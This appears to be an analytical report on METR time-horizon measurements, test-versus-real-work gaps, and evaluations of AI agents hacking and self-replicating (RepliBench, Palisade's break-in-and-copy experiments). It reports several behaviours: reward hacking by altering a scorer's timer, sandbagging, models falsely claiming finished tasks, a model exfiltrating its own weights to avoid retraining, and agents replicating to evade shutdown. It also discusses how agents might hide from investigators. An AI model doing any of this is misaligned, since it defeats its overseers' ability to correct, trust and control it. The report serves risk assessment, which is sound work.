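Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. Timing one 40-hour task properly means paying several specialists for a week each, and some of them will fail. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of these and estimated the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks in the whole suite and relied on an expert's estimate. The top of the scale, where the best agents now are, therefore relies most on estimates.

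The small number of long tasks also explains the wide intervals. Before the January revision, as shash42 pointed out in *how to game the metr plot* (2025), the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the revision, METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, and the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Adding tasks helps only until the best agents pass almost all of those too, at which point the suite is saturated. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies beyond the data and depends on the curve's assumed shape. This makes the estimate very uncertain, as with Opus 4.6, where the upper end of the interval is more than twelve times the lower end. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), warned that saturation was making results more sensitive to analysts'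 choices. He gave the modelling mistake as an example, since correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

A saturated test can make an agent look either stronger or weaker than it is. Sceptics are right that nobody should quote "12 hours" as a measured length. But the same interval allowed for 66 hours, and an agent that passes every task may be able to finish much longer ones than the test can measure.

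A model's estimated horizon also depends on the software around it. When METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference in average score, and both did better in Vivaria. A horizon therefore measures a model together with its tools, and someone who builds better tools may get better results from the same model than METR did.

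### Successes obtained by cheating

An agent can sometimes pass an automatic scorer's checks without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a task asks for a faster version of a program and the scorer times it, an agent can get full marks by altering the timer, even though the program is as slow as before.

METR looks for such runs by having language models read the run records, searching for suspicious keywords and phrases, and having staff inspect some runs by hand. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. METR also repairs the tasks. Some of those it altered or dropped in January were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

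Undetected cheating distorts the results most on long tasks, because there are so few of them. If an agent passed three of the 31 long tasks by cheating and nobody noticed, its measured success rate on them would rise by about ten percentage points. In the invented example above, changing one failure at 16 hours to a success raises the 50% horizon from 2 hours to about 2 hours 21 minutes. Cheating is probably also easier to miss on long tasks, because reviewers have a longer record to read.

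Scoring every cheating run as a failure can underestimate an agent. An agent that found a shortcut in the first ten minutes may never have tried to do the task without cheating, and it might have succeeded if it had. Its true ability lies somewhere between the horizon that counts cheating runs as successes and the one that counts them as failures. The growth rate is more reliable, provided that reviewers miss cheating about as often in new models as they did in old ones. If newer models hide it better, their horizons are inflated and the measured doubling time is too short.

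### The distance between 50% and 80%

An employer would not keep someone who failed half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. (These come from the original task suite, on which GPT-5 scored lower than in the table above.) GPT-5's 80% horizon was therefore less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Extending the same curve to 99% gives about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

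Part of this gap comes from the formula. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa explained that two fitted numbers per model are too few to describe the top and the bottom of the curve separately, so better performance on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. In the invented example, the extra success at 16 hours raises the 50% horizon but flattens the whole curve, and the 80% horizon drops from 34 minutes to 30 even though the agent did no worse on any task. Kwa described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), praises METR's modelling for getting the main story right but argues that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

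The logistic curve isn't based on a theory of how agents fail either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the agent had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of the work. The two curves ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but they differ more on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, exponential decay gives a success rate of 6%, while GPT-5's logistic curve, calculated from its 50% and 80% horizons, gives 24%. The estimated chance that an agent could complete a harmful project well beyond its horizon can therefore differ about fourfold depending on the choice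 of curve, which the data barely constrain.

A success rate of 50% could mean that an agent has an even chance at every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR's results fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models they studied. If an agent's repeated runs at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

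This weakens the argument that an unreliable agent will succeed if it makes enough attempts, because the argument assumes the attempts are independent. Fifty attempts on the same well-defended network may all fail for the same reason. Attempts on fifty different networks are much closer to independent, so an unreliable agent is more useful to criminals who don't care whom they rob than to a spy with one target.

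### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI models. They used item response theory, the mathematics behind standardised school tests, which estimates how difficult each question is from who answers it correctly. Their main model gives each task its own difficulty and lets the relation between difficulty and the time humans take curve to fit the results, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line.

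The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A typical 25-minute task in the suite was therefore barely harder for AI models than a typical 3-minute one. A small improvement could move an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on tasks they had not used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, predicted the results in each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in twelve ways. Their curve had a better average score on all twelve than their baseline, a close variant of METR's method. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. Some of these models' revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models,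 the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The reanalysis therefore makes progress in the GPT-4 era look less dramatic, but the climb from one hour to twelve remains just as steep. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each AI model that does not depend on human time, and after rescaling, it matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart may measure a real general ability at software tasks more accurately than it measures hours.

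But hours matter a great deal for judging danger, because the thresholds are long projects. Nguyen and Fithian had data only up to about 30 hours and warned that the relation could flatten or steepen again after that. If it flattens, an agent that can do a week's work might need little improvement to do a month's. If it steepens, agents could keep improving for a long time and still be limited to about a week's work. METR's newer, longer tasks extend the scale into this range, where researchers have the least experience interpreting task length.

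The time a task takes people may also fail to predict how hard it is for AI models. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, it found only a weak relation between how long a question took people and how often models answered correctly. The formula still produces a horizon when the relation is this weak, but that horizon is not a meaningful measure of what a model can do.

### Why the growth rate is firmer than the horizons

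METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, end of November 2026) recalculated the results without that assumption. It accounted for the small number of people timed on each task, their failed attempts, and tasks whose times were only rough estimates.

Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts did. The horizons would change most if METR's experts were systematically faster or slower than the experts people have in mind when they read the chart. If that difference were as large as the ordinary variation between experts, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon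 could really be 17 hours or 92.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, mostly because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the November rate.

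An error that grows with task length is more serious. One such error would arise if METR assigns stronger experts to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test and asked METR for the data to check. The recorded lengths of the hard tasks would then be too short. Recent models, the ones that can do those tasks, would have longer true horizons than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

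METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, that its human times are probably too long as estimates of professional work. Its experts start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and a professional who already knew the project would need less time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that METR also acknowledges the downward bias from leaving out failed attempts. The two errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

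Even if the past growth rate is well established, future growth could follow several paths. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they fit the past about equally well but diverged sharply in their forecasts, which matters most for estimating dates.

### What a one-week horizon means

An agent with a 50% horizon of one week, or about 40 hours, should succeed about half the time at tasks like those in METR's suite that would take a skilled newcomer a week. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a week's task in eight hours, so it could start in the evening and be done before anyone came to work.

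The figure also doesn't mean that the agent can do a week of anyone's job. An employee draws on earlier conversations, knowledge of the company and familiarity with its systems. METR deliberately leaves these out so that the tests are fair to newcomers. The tasks are also tidy. METR rated those in its original suites on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and they averaged 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. The November update found agents much weaker on work that calls for judgment, such as designing a useful test of AI models, than on work that a program can check.

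The horizon also varies by field. METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, but the horizons themselves were very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so an agent that can finish week-long tasks in software could be limited to tasks of a few minutes in another field.

If autonomous replication requires four-week tasks, in line with the estimate that *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports, an agent with a one-week horizon is two doublings short. An attacker who can accept a low success rate may not need both. But the estimate is for replication as a single long task of the kind METR measures, when much of it consists of getting money and computers from organisations that have reasons to refuse, so an agent could write a month's worth of software and still fail an identity check that takes a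 person ten minutes.

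## Checking test results against real work

Capable agents can also fail at short jobs other than a ten-minute identity check. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, noted that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, although their test results were improving very quickly. Agents are much better now, but they still do worse at real work than at tests, and several organisations have recently tried to measure the difference.

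### Why a short job can be harder than a long test

A person might need months to rewrite a large program in another language so that it passes the 5,000 automatic checks that came with the original. An agent given this task has a complete goal from the start and can run the checks at any time to see which ones fail. A good analyst might need an afternoon to advise a manager on which of three products the company should drop. But the manager may not have mentioned that one product keeps an important customer happy, nobody will know for a year whether the advice was right, and no program can grade the answer. An agent given this task has to decide what to find out, which figures to distrust and when it knows enough.

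Quick checks make an unreliable agent much more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, the attempts are independent and a check catches every failure, ten attempts give a 97% chance of success. Without a check, the agent submits its first attempt, which is right 30% of the time. But if each check takes three months, ten attempts take two and a half years.

Training makes the difference larger. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. This works best where a program can do the scoring, as in coding and mathematics. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautioned that progress on work that is harder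 to verify may not have sped up as much. Most of METR's original tasks are also scored automatically, so its chart tracks the kind of work at which developers can most easily make agents better.

### Tests of judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR includes two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

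These models are improving, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to run. No one can convert the two grades into hours of human work to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

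*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well a model can judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs on which people tended to agree about which proposal was better. A human researcher agrees with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so the model may be barely better than chance, but it is very unlikely to match the researchers. The test's answers are also themselves open to dispute, since people still disagree with about a quarter of them even after the filtering.

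Tests like these are much rarer than automatic ones. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten working days of access to run a few evaluations of its own, including an open-ended research task that required a written report.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI judges the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

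The score is the share of a marking scheme that the work satisfies, not the share of jobs an agent could take over. A report that satisfies two-thirds of the scheme might save an employee most of a day, or it might contain a mistake that takes longer to find than it would have taken them to write the report.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check its own work would not fix these problems.

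Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on real work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although their scores are about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Any formula that converts test results into real-work ability will therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has a much larger sample of real work because its researchers use agents all day. It published measurements in two posts with the same main title. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains the method. An AI agent, used as a classifier, examines the work that researchers gave to coding agents, judges whether each task succeeded, and estimates how long a person would have needed.

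The second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, has the newer results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are low numbers beside a test horizon of about a work week. They are also large improvements for seven months.

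OpenAI's agents rely on human help for much of what they achieve. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the total success rate on such tasks, with help, was at least 70%. This explains how OpenAI could announce an automated "research intern" in September even though its agents usually failed at half a day's work when left alone. OpenAI said the intern could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it works under direction, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of the work researchers gave to agents.

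The results also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If agents were simply better at coding than at judgment, we would expect the opposite, so the fact that a task is programming is a poor reason to expect an agent to succeed at it. Inference and serving code has to work quickly inside a large system with many other parts, so passing a check in isolation may be only a small part of the job. The inference and serving tasks may also have been longer.

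OpenAI's method may even make the agents look more capable than they are. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish, and these probably include a disproportionate share of work that is hard to check.

### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success in tests and in the companies' own work. METR's tests cannot reliably measure the newest models, so Naam uses estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon it would probably have on METR's scale. For the same models, the estimated test horizon is 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. Google's figure comes from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes how the company designed and tested the model. Google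 DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the card as updated on 13 October.

Naam also gives factors of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on an estimated test horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. These factors imply a real-work horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. But they compare each company's internal work with the best test result anywhere, so they mix the difference between tests and work with the difference between models. The factors of 33 and 41 are fairer, and put the corresponding test horizons at six to seven hours.

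Naam concludes that influential forecasts badly overstate what agents can do. The original *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, implies horizons more than 110 times as long as those in either company's work. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

The direction of the first claim is hard to dispute, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, which it described as easier and more verifiable. The size of the difference is less certain because the two horizons measure different things. METR times people at its tasks, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would have needed. METR's agents also work alone until they finish or run out of time. An OpenAI researcher who sees an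 agent going slightly wrong will probably correct it at once, and the task then no longer counts as completed without help, even though the agent might have recovered.

Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil, such as making a promising idea work when the idea is wrong. METR removes broken tasks from its test suite, but impossible requests can't all be removed from a real job. Critics have raised this point with Naam, and it matters most when the required success rate is high. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent or person can reach 80% on tasks of any length.

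The choice of 80% therefore has a large effect. A rough calculation of its size takes three hours as the typical length of OpenAI's shorter tasks and six as that of the longer ones (more exactly, the geometric means of 2.8 and 5.7 hours), then draws the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

| Horizon in OpenAI's work | March | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
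| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure at 80% is close to Naam's 12 minutes, which suggests that the calculation is not wildly off. At 50%, if the latest agents have a test horizon of about 40 hours, that is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in real work. This is still a big discount, but only about half of Naam's.

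The table bears on the claim of a growing difference too. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, horizons should have grown 3.9 times between March and October. At 50% success, the agents fell somewhat short of that. At 80%, they fell far short, as Naam found. But the 80% horizon lies well below the lengths of the tasks behind it, so tiny changes in the data move it a long way. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, and the 50% horizon would change by only six minutes. (A lower success rate on long tasks raises the result for short ones because it makes the curve steeper.)

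The evidence for a growing difference is thin. Naam's comparison of growth covers one company over four months, and monthly measurements would supply five points at most. OpenAI's researchers also gave agents longer and more high-level tasks as the agents improved during the year, and people tend to give harder problems to tools they trust more. Harder tasks would hold down the success rate even if the agents were improving as fast as METR's chart implies. The difference may well be growing, since developers train hardest on work that programs can check, but it will take another year or so of data to establish that.

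Even a correct ratio of hours would not measure the ratio of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. This is especially relevant here because Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI models. Horizons of 9 and 12 minutes are in the middle of that range. If real work follows the same pattern, a small improvement could triple those horizons and reduce Naam's factors to between 10 and 15.

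Naam's data also leave out Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was well ahead of OpenAI's model in Epoch AI's real-work test, so the best agents may have a longer real-work horizon than either company's figures indicate. Naam is right that Anthropic should publish comparable data. Until it does, a reasonable discount for ordinary research work is a factor of 10 to 40, or roughly one to one and a half years of progress at the latest rate.

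### Harmful work that an agent can check

Office work is a poor model for some crimes, such as breaking into computer systems. An agent attempting a break-in often learns within seconds whether it worked, because it either gains access or gets an error. Developers and security researchers can also build any number of practice systems with automatic scoring, so agents can train on the skill directly. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The discount from tests to reality is probably much smaller than 33 for finding and exploiting flaws.

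An agent's test results don't perfectly predict how it would do on a real network. A practice system usually lets an agent fail any number of times, but failed attempts on a real network can set off alarms, and the owners may block the agent or change the system while it works.

Staying hidden is different because the agent gets little feedback on whether it is succeeding. If nobody has shut it down after a week, its precautions may have worked, or investigators may be watching to find its other copies. By the time it gets clear feedback, it is too late to use it. An agent can rehearse against detection software that it can obtain and run, so part of the problem is checkable, but it can't rehearse against a particular employee who notices an odd bill. Long strategies have the same difficulty, since an agent that spends three months gaining a manager's trust won't know until the end whether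 the plan was any good. The weaknesses that Epoch AI found, relying on first attempts and preferring its own work to better alternatives, are serious in such a project.

The discount therefore rises with the thresholds set out earlier:

| Threshold | Parts an agent can check quickly | Parts that need judgment | Likely discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed damage | Finding a flaw; gaining access | Responding to defenders | Small, especially if a person chooses the target and the timing |
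| Small rogue deployment | Starting more agents; finding spare computers | Looking normal to reviewers | Moderate |
| Self-supporting replication | Installing copies; receiving payments | Avoiding suspicion for weeks; managing money | Moderate to large |
| Surviving a shutdown effort | Replacing lost copies | Predicting what investigators will do | Large |
| Control of major institutions | Very little | Almost everything | Largest |

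These results could understate or overstate how close agents are to causing serious harm. Epoch AI's standard for an employee includes qualities a criminal doesn't need. A fraudulent email doesn't have to be good if one recipient in a thousand pays, and damaging a system doesn't take the care that maintaining one does. On the other hand, OpenAI's agents work among people who want them to succeed and explain what they need. A rogue agent would face people trying to stop it, and no study of office work measures how well it would do against them.

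To see how much the discount matters, we can imagine a harmful project with two parts, a break-in as hard as a 40-hour test task and a period of hiding that takes 20 hours of an expert's judgment. Both lengths are invented. We assume the agent has a 50% test horizon of 40 hours and that its success rate falls as steeply with task length as GPT-5's did on METR's tests. For discounted parts, we use the October curve from OpenAI's work.

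| Where the discount applies | Break-in succeeds | Hiding succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 64% | 32% |
| Hiding only | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| Both parts | 13% | 19% | 2% |

The middle row is the most realistic, though it assumes that the two parts succeed or fail independently. A 9% success rate would still mean about 90 successes across a thousand target companies. The agent also hardly needs to hide if the damage takes only one night.

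## Testing hacking and self-replication

Researchers can infer some of what agents could do in harmful projects from their performance on software tasks and office work. They can also test agents directly on harmful tasks, in closed networks where a success hurts nobody. The main decision is whether to test each skill that a harmful project needs or to have an agent attempt the whole project.

### Separate skills or the whole chain

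A component test covers one step of a project, with the earlier steps already done. The agent might start with a rented computer and have to install a model on it, or start with an empty account and have to rent the computer. Component tests are good at ruling out danger, because agents that can't do a required step can't do the project, however good they are at the rest.

An agent that passes every component test may still fail at the whole project, because early mistakes can cause problems later. For example, an agent that rents a computer with too small a disk may not find out until hours later, when the model's files don't fit. A test of installation alone would miss this mistake, because it would start the agent on a machine with enough space. A whole-chain test catches such problems, and a single success proves that the agent can complete the chain under the conditions of the test.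 Failures are harder to interpret, because the agent may have been nowhere near succeeding or may have got just one detail wrong. Testers can partly solve this by recording how far each run got.

Even a clear failure on a component test rules out danger only if the step is necessary and the agent tried to pass. An agent that can't rent a computer may be able to break into one. An agent may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that some models can sandbag when told to. AISI also searched the records of more than 2,700 test runs for models that reasoned about underperforming without being told to, and found none. The search would have missed any model that didn't write such reasoning down.

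### RepliBench

The fullest set of component tests for self-replication is AISI's *RepliBench*, which came out in 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover the four abilities in AISI's fault tree (obtaining parameters, obtaining resources, replicating and persisting). They include:

- signing up for a cloud computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks
- copying a model's parameters out of a network, with security of varying strength
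- getting an invented person through a simple identity check
- installing copies across several machines, where each copy must be able to do the same
- building a system to control a network of machines, from a fixed specification

AISI tested seven models. The best, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* identifies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. These scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so they are less impressive than they look. If attempts are independent, a 50% score means the model succeeds on only about 7% of single attempts. An agent that had to complete four such steps in a row, with one try at each, would succeed in about one in 50,000 runs. If it could try each step ten times and recognise when it had succeeded, it would succeed in about one in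 16. With the same score, replication could therefore be hopeless or merely unlikely, depending on whether the agent can retry steps in the real world.

Models did best when they had a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, often because it tried to draw an identity card from scratch with simple graphics software. AISI concluded that agents would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without human help. Models also had trouble getting parameters past more realistic security and setting up copies that would keep running.

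Some failures had less to do with skill. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or noticed that the setting was a simulation and refused to continue. Someone could train an open-weight model not to refuse, so these failures are poor evidence that an agent lacks the ability.

The scores rose quickly. AISI found that on 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still better at getting money and computers than at installing themselves on a computer and staying there. AISI cautioned that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. The identity check is probably the most dated result. AISI expected scores on it to improve substantially because much better image generators appeared soon after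 the test.

The *Trends Report* also says there is no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to.

Other researchers have seen models copy themselves without being told to, but under conditions that encouraged it. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep a service running on a group of computers while an automatic process kept shutting down the copies that provided it. They tested 21 configurations (some models were tested twice, with and without extended reasoning). In ten of these, the agent started at least one more copy in 80% or more of its runs. But only seven ever moved the service to a separate deployment, which was the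 only way to save it. Most of the others only added copies where the process would remove them. Starting more copies is a normal way to keep a service available, so the experiment shows that agents will replicate to achieve an assigned goal, and that the models of 2025 were mostly bad at it.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a more worrying experiment with Claude 3 Opus. Researchers trained the model on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled setting, it then copied out its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI's finding therefore holds for ordinary tests, but a model can behave very differently in other circumstances.

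### Breaking in and installing a copy

RepliBench doesn't test whether one agent can replicate itself from start to finish. Pan and colleagues came closer in a 2025 paper, where agents had to get a working copy of themselves running without human help. Of the 32 AI systems they tested, 11 succeeded, including one with only 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts. But the agents had direct access to the place where the copy would run, so they didn't have to break in.

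*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, May 2026) tested whether an agent could also break into the machine it copied a model to. The agent, running on one machine, received a single written instruction and no further help. It had to get into a second machine through a flaw in a website running there, find login details, copy across a model's parameters and the software that runs them, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

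| Model that did the work | Release | What it copied | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
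| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own parameters, which are stored on their companies' servers, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore a forecast of what an open-weight model might do once it is as capable as Opus 4.6.

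The rates also leave out runs in which the model refused. That is right for measuring capability, but it raises some models' rates a lot. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in only 15% of all runs. Qwen3.5-122B refused even more often, in 77 of 124 runs. The refusals were inconsistent, though, and anyone can remove an open-weight model's safety training.

The researchers recorded how far each run got, and the counts for the three Claude models show where the improvement came from.

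| Runs that reached each stage | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the parameters | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copy | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 2 | 6 | 29 |

When these models failed, it was after they had hacked the target. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to move the files, which fits AISI's finding that 2025 models were weak at installing themselves. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 had mostly overcome this weakness.

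The success rate rose from 16% to 81% in the three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but progress on the individual stages was more gradual. Opus 4.5 could already copy the parameters and usually got the copy started, but the copy rarely answered. When a project is a chain of steps, agents can get better at one step after another while the overall success rate stays low. That rate can then rise quickly once they manage the last step, so people who watch only the overall rate will get little warning.

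The Qwen copies could also make further copies. Starting from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, Qwen3.5-122B made another working copy in 9% of runs at the second target and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. It did this from one instruction in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. They do not give a success rate for this demonstration, so it is unclear how often such a chain would succeed.

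The targets were very weak, each with one easily exploited flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall, a limit on repeated attempts or software that detects intruders. The researchers had left login details where a successful intruder would find them, which is rare on real websites. They also told the agent where the target was and made sure the target had a suitable graphics processor and enough disk space for the model, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen.

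These advantages matter because the number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other on average. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable targets before someone shut it down, and at 6%, about 17. Few machines on the internet have the right hardware, and fewer still are this badly protected. The researchers think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck, and they didn't test whether an agent could do it.

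Speed would favour the agent, because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure the paper quotes. But that figure comes from ordinary intrusions. An agent that moves 119 gigabytes and then runs an expensive processor at full load is much easier to notice than an intruder reading email, at least if the machine's owner checks the bills.

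An agent that breaks into machines doesn't have to open an account, so it avoids the identity check that every model failed in RepliBench. Failing that check ruled out one way of getting computers but didn't rule out replication in general.

### Simulated company networks

To test agents against harder targets, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company. An attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

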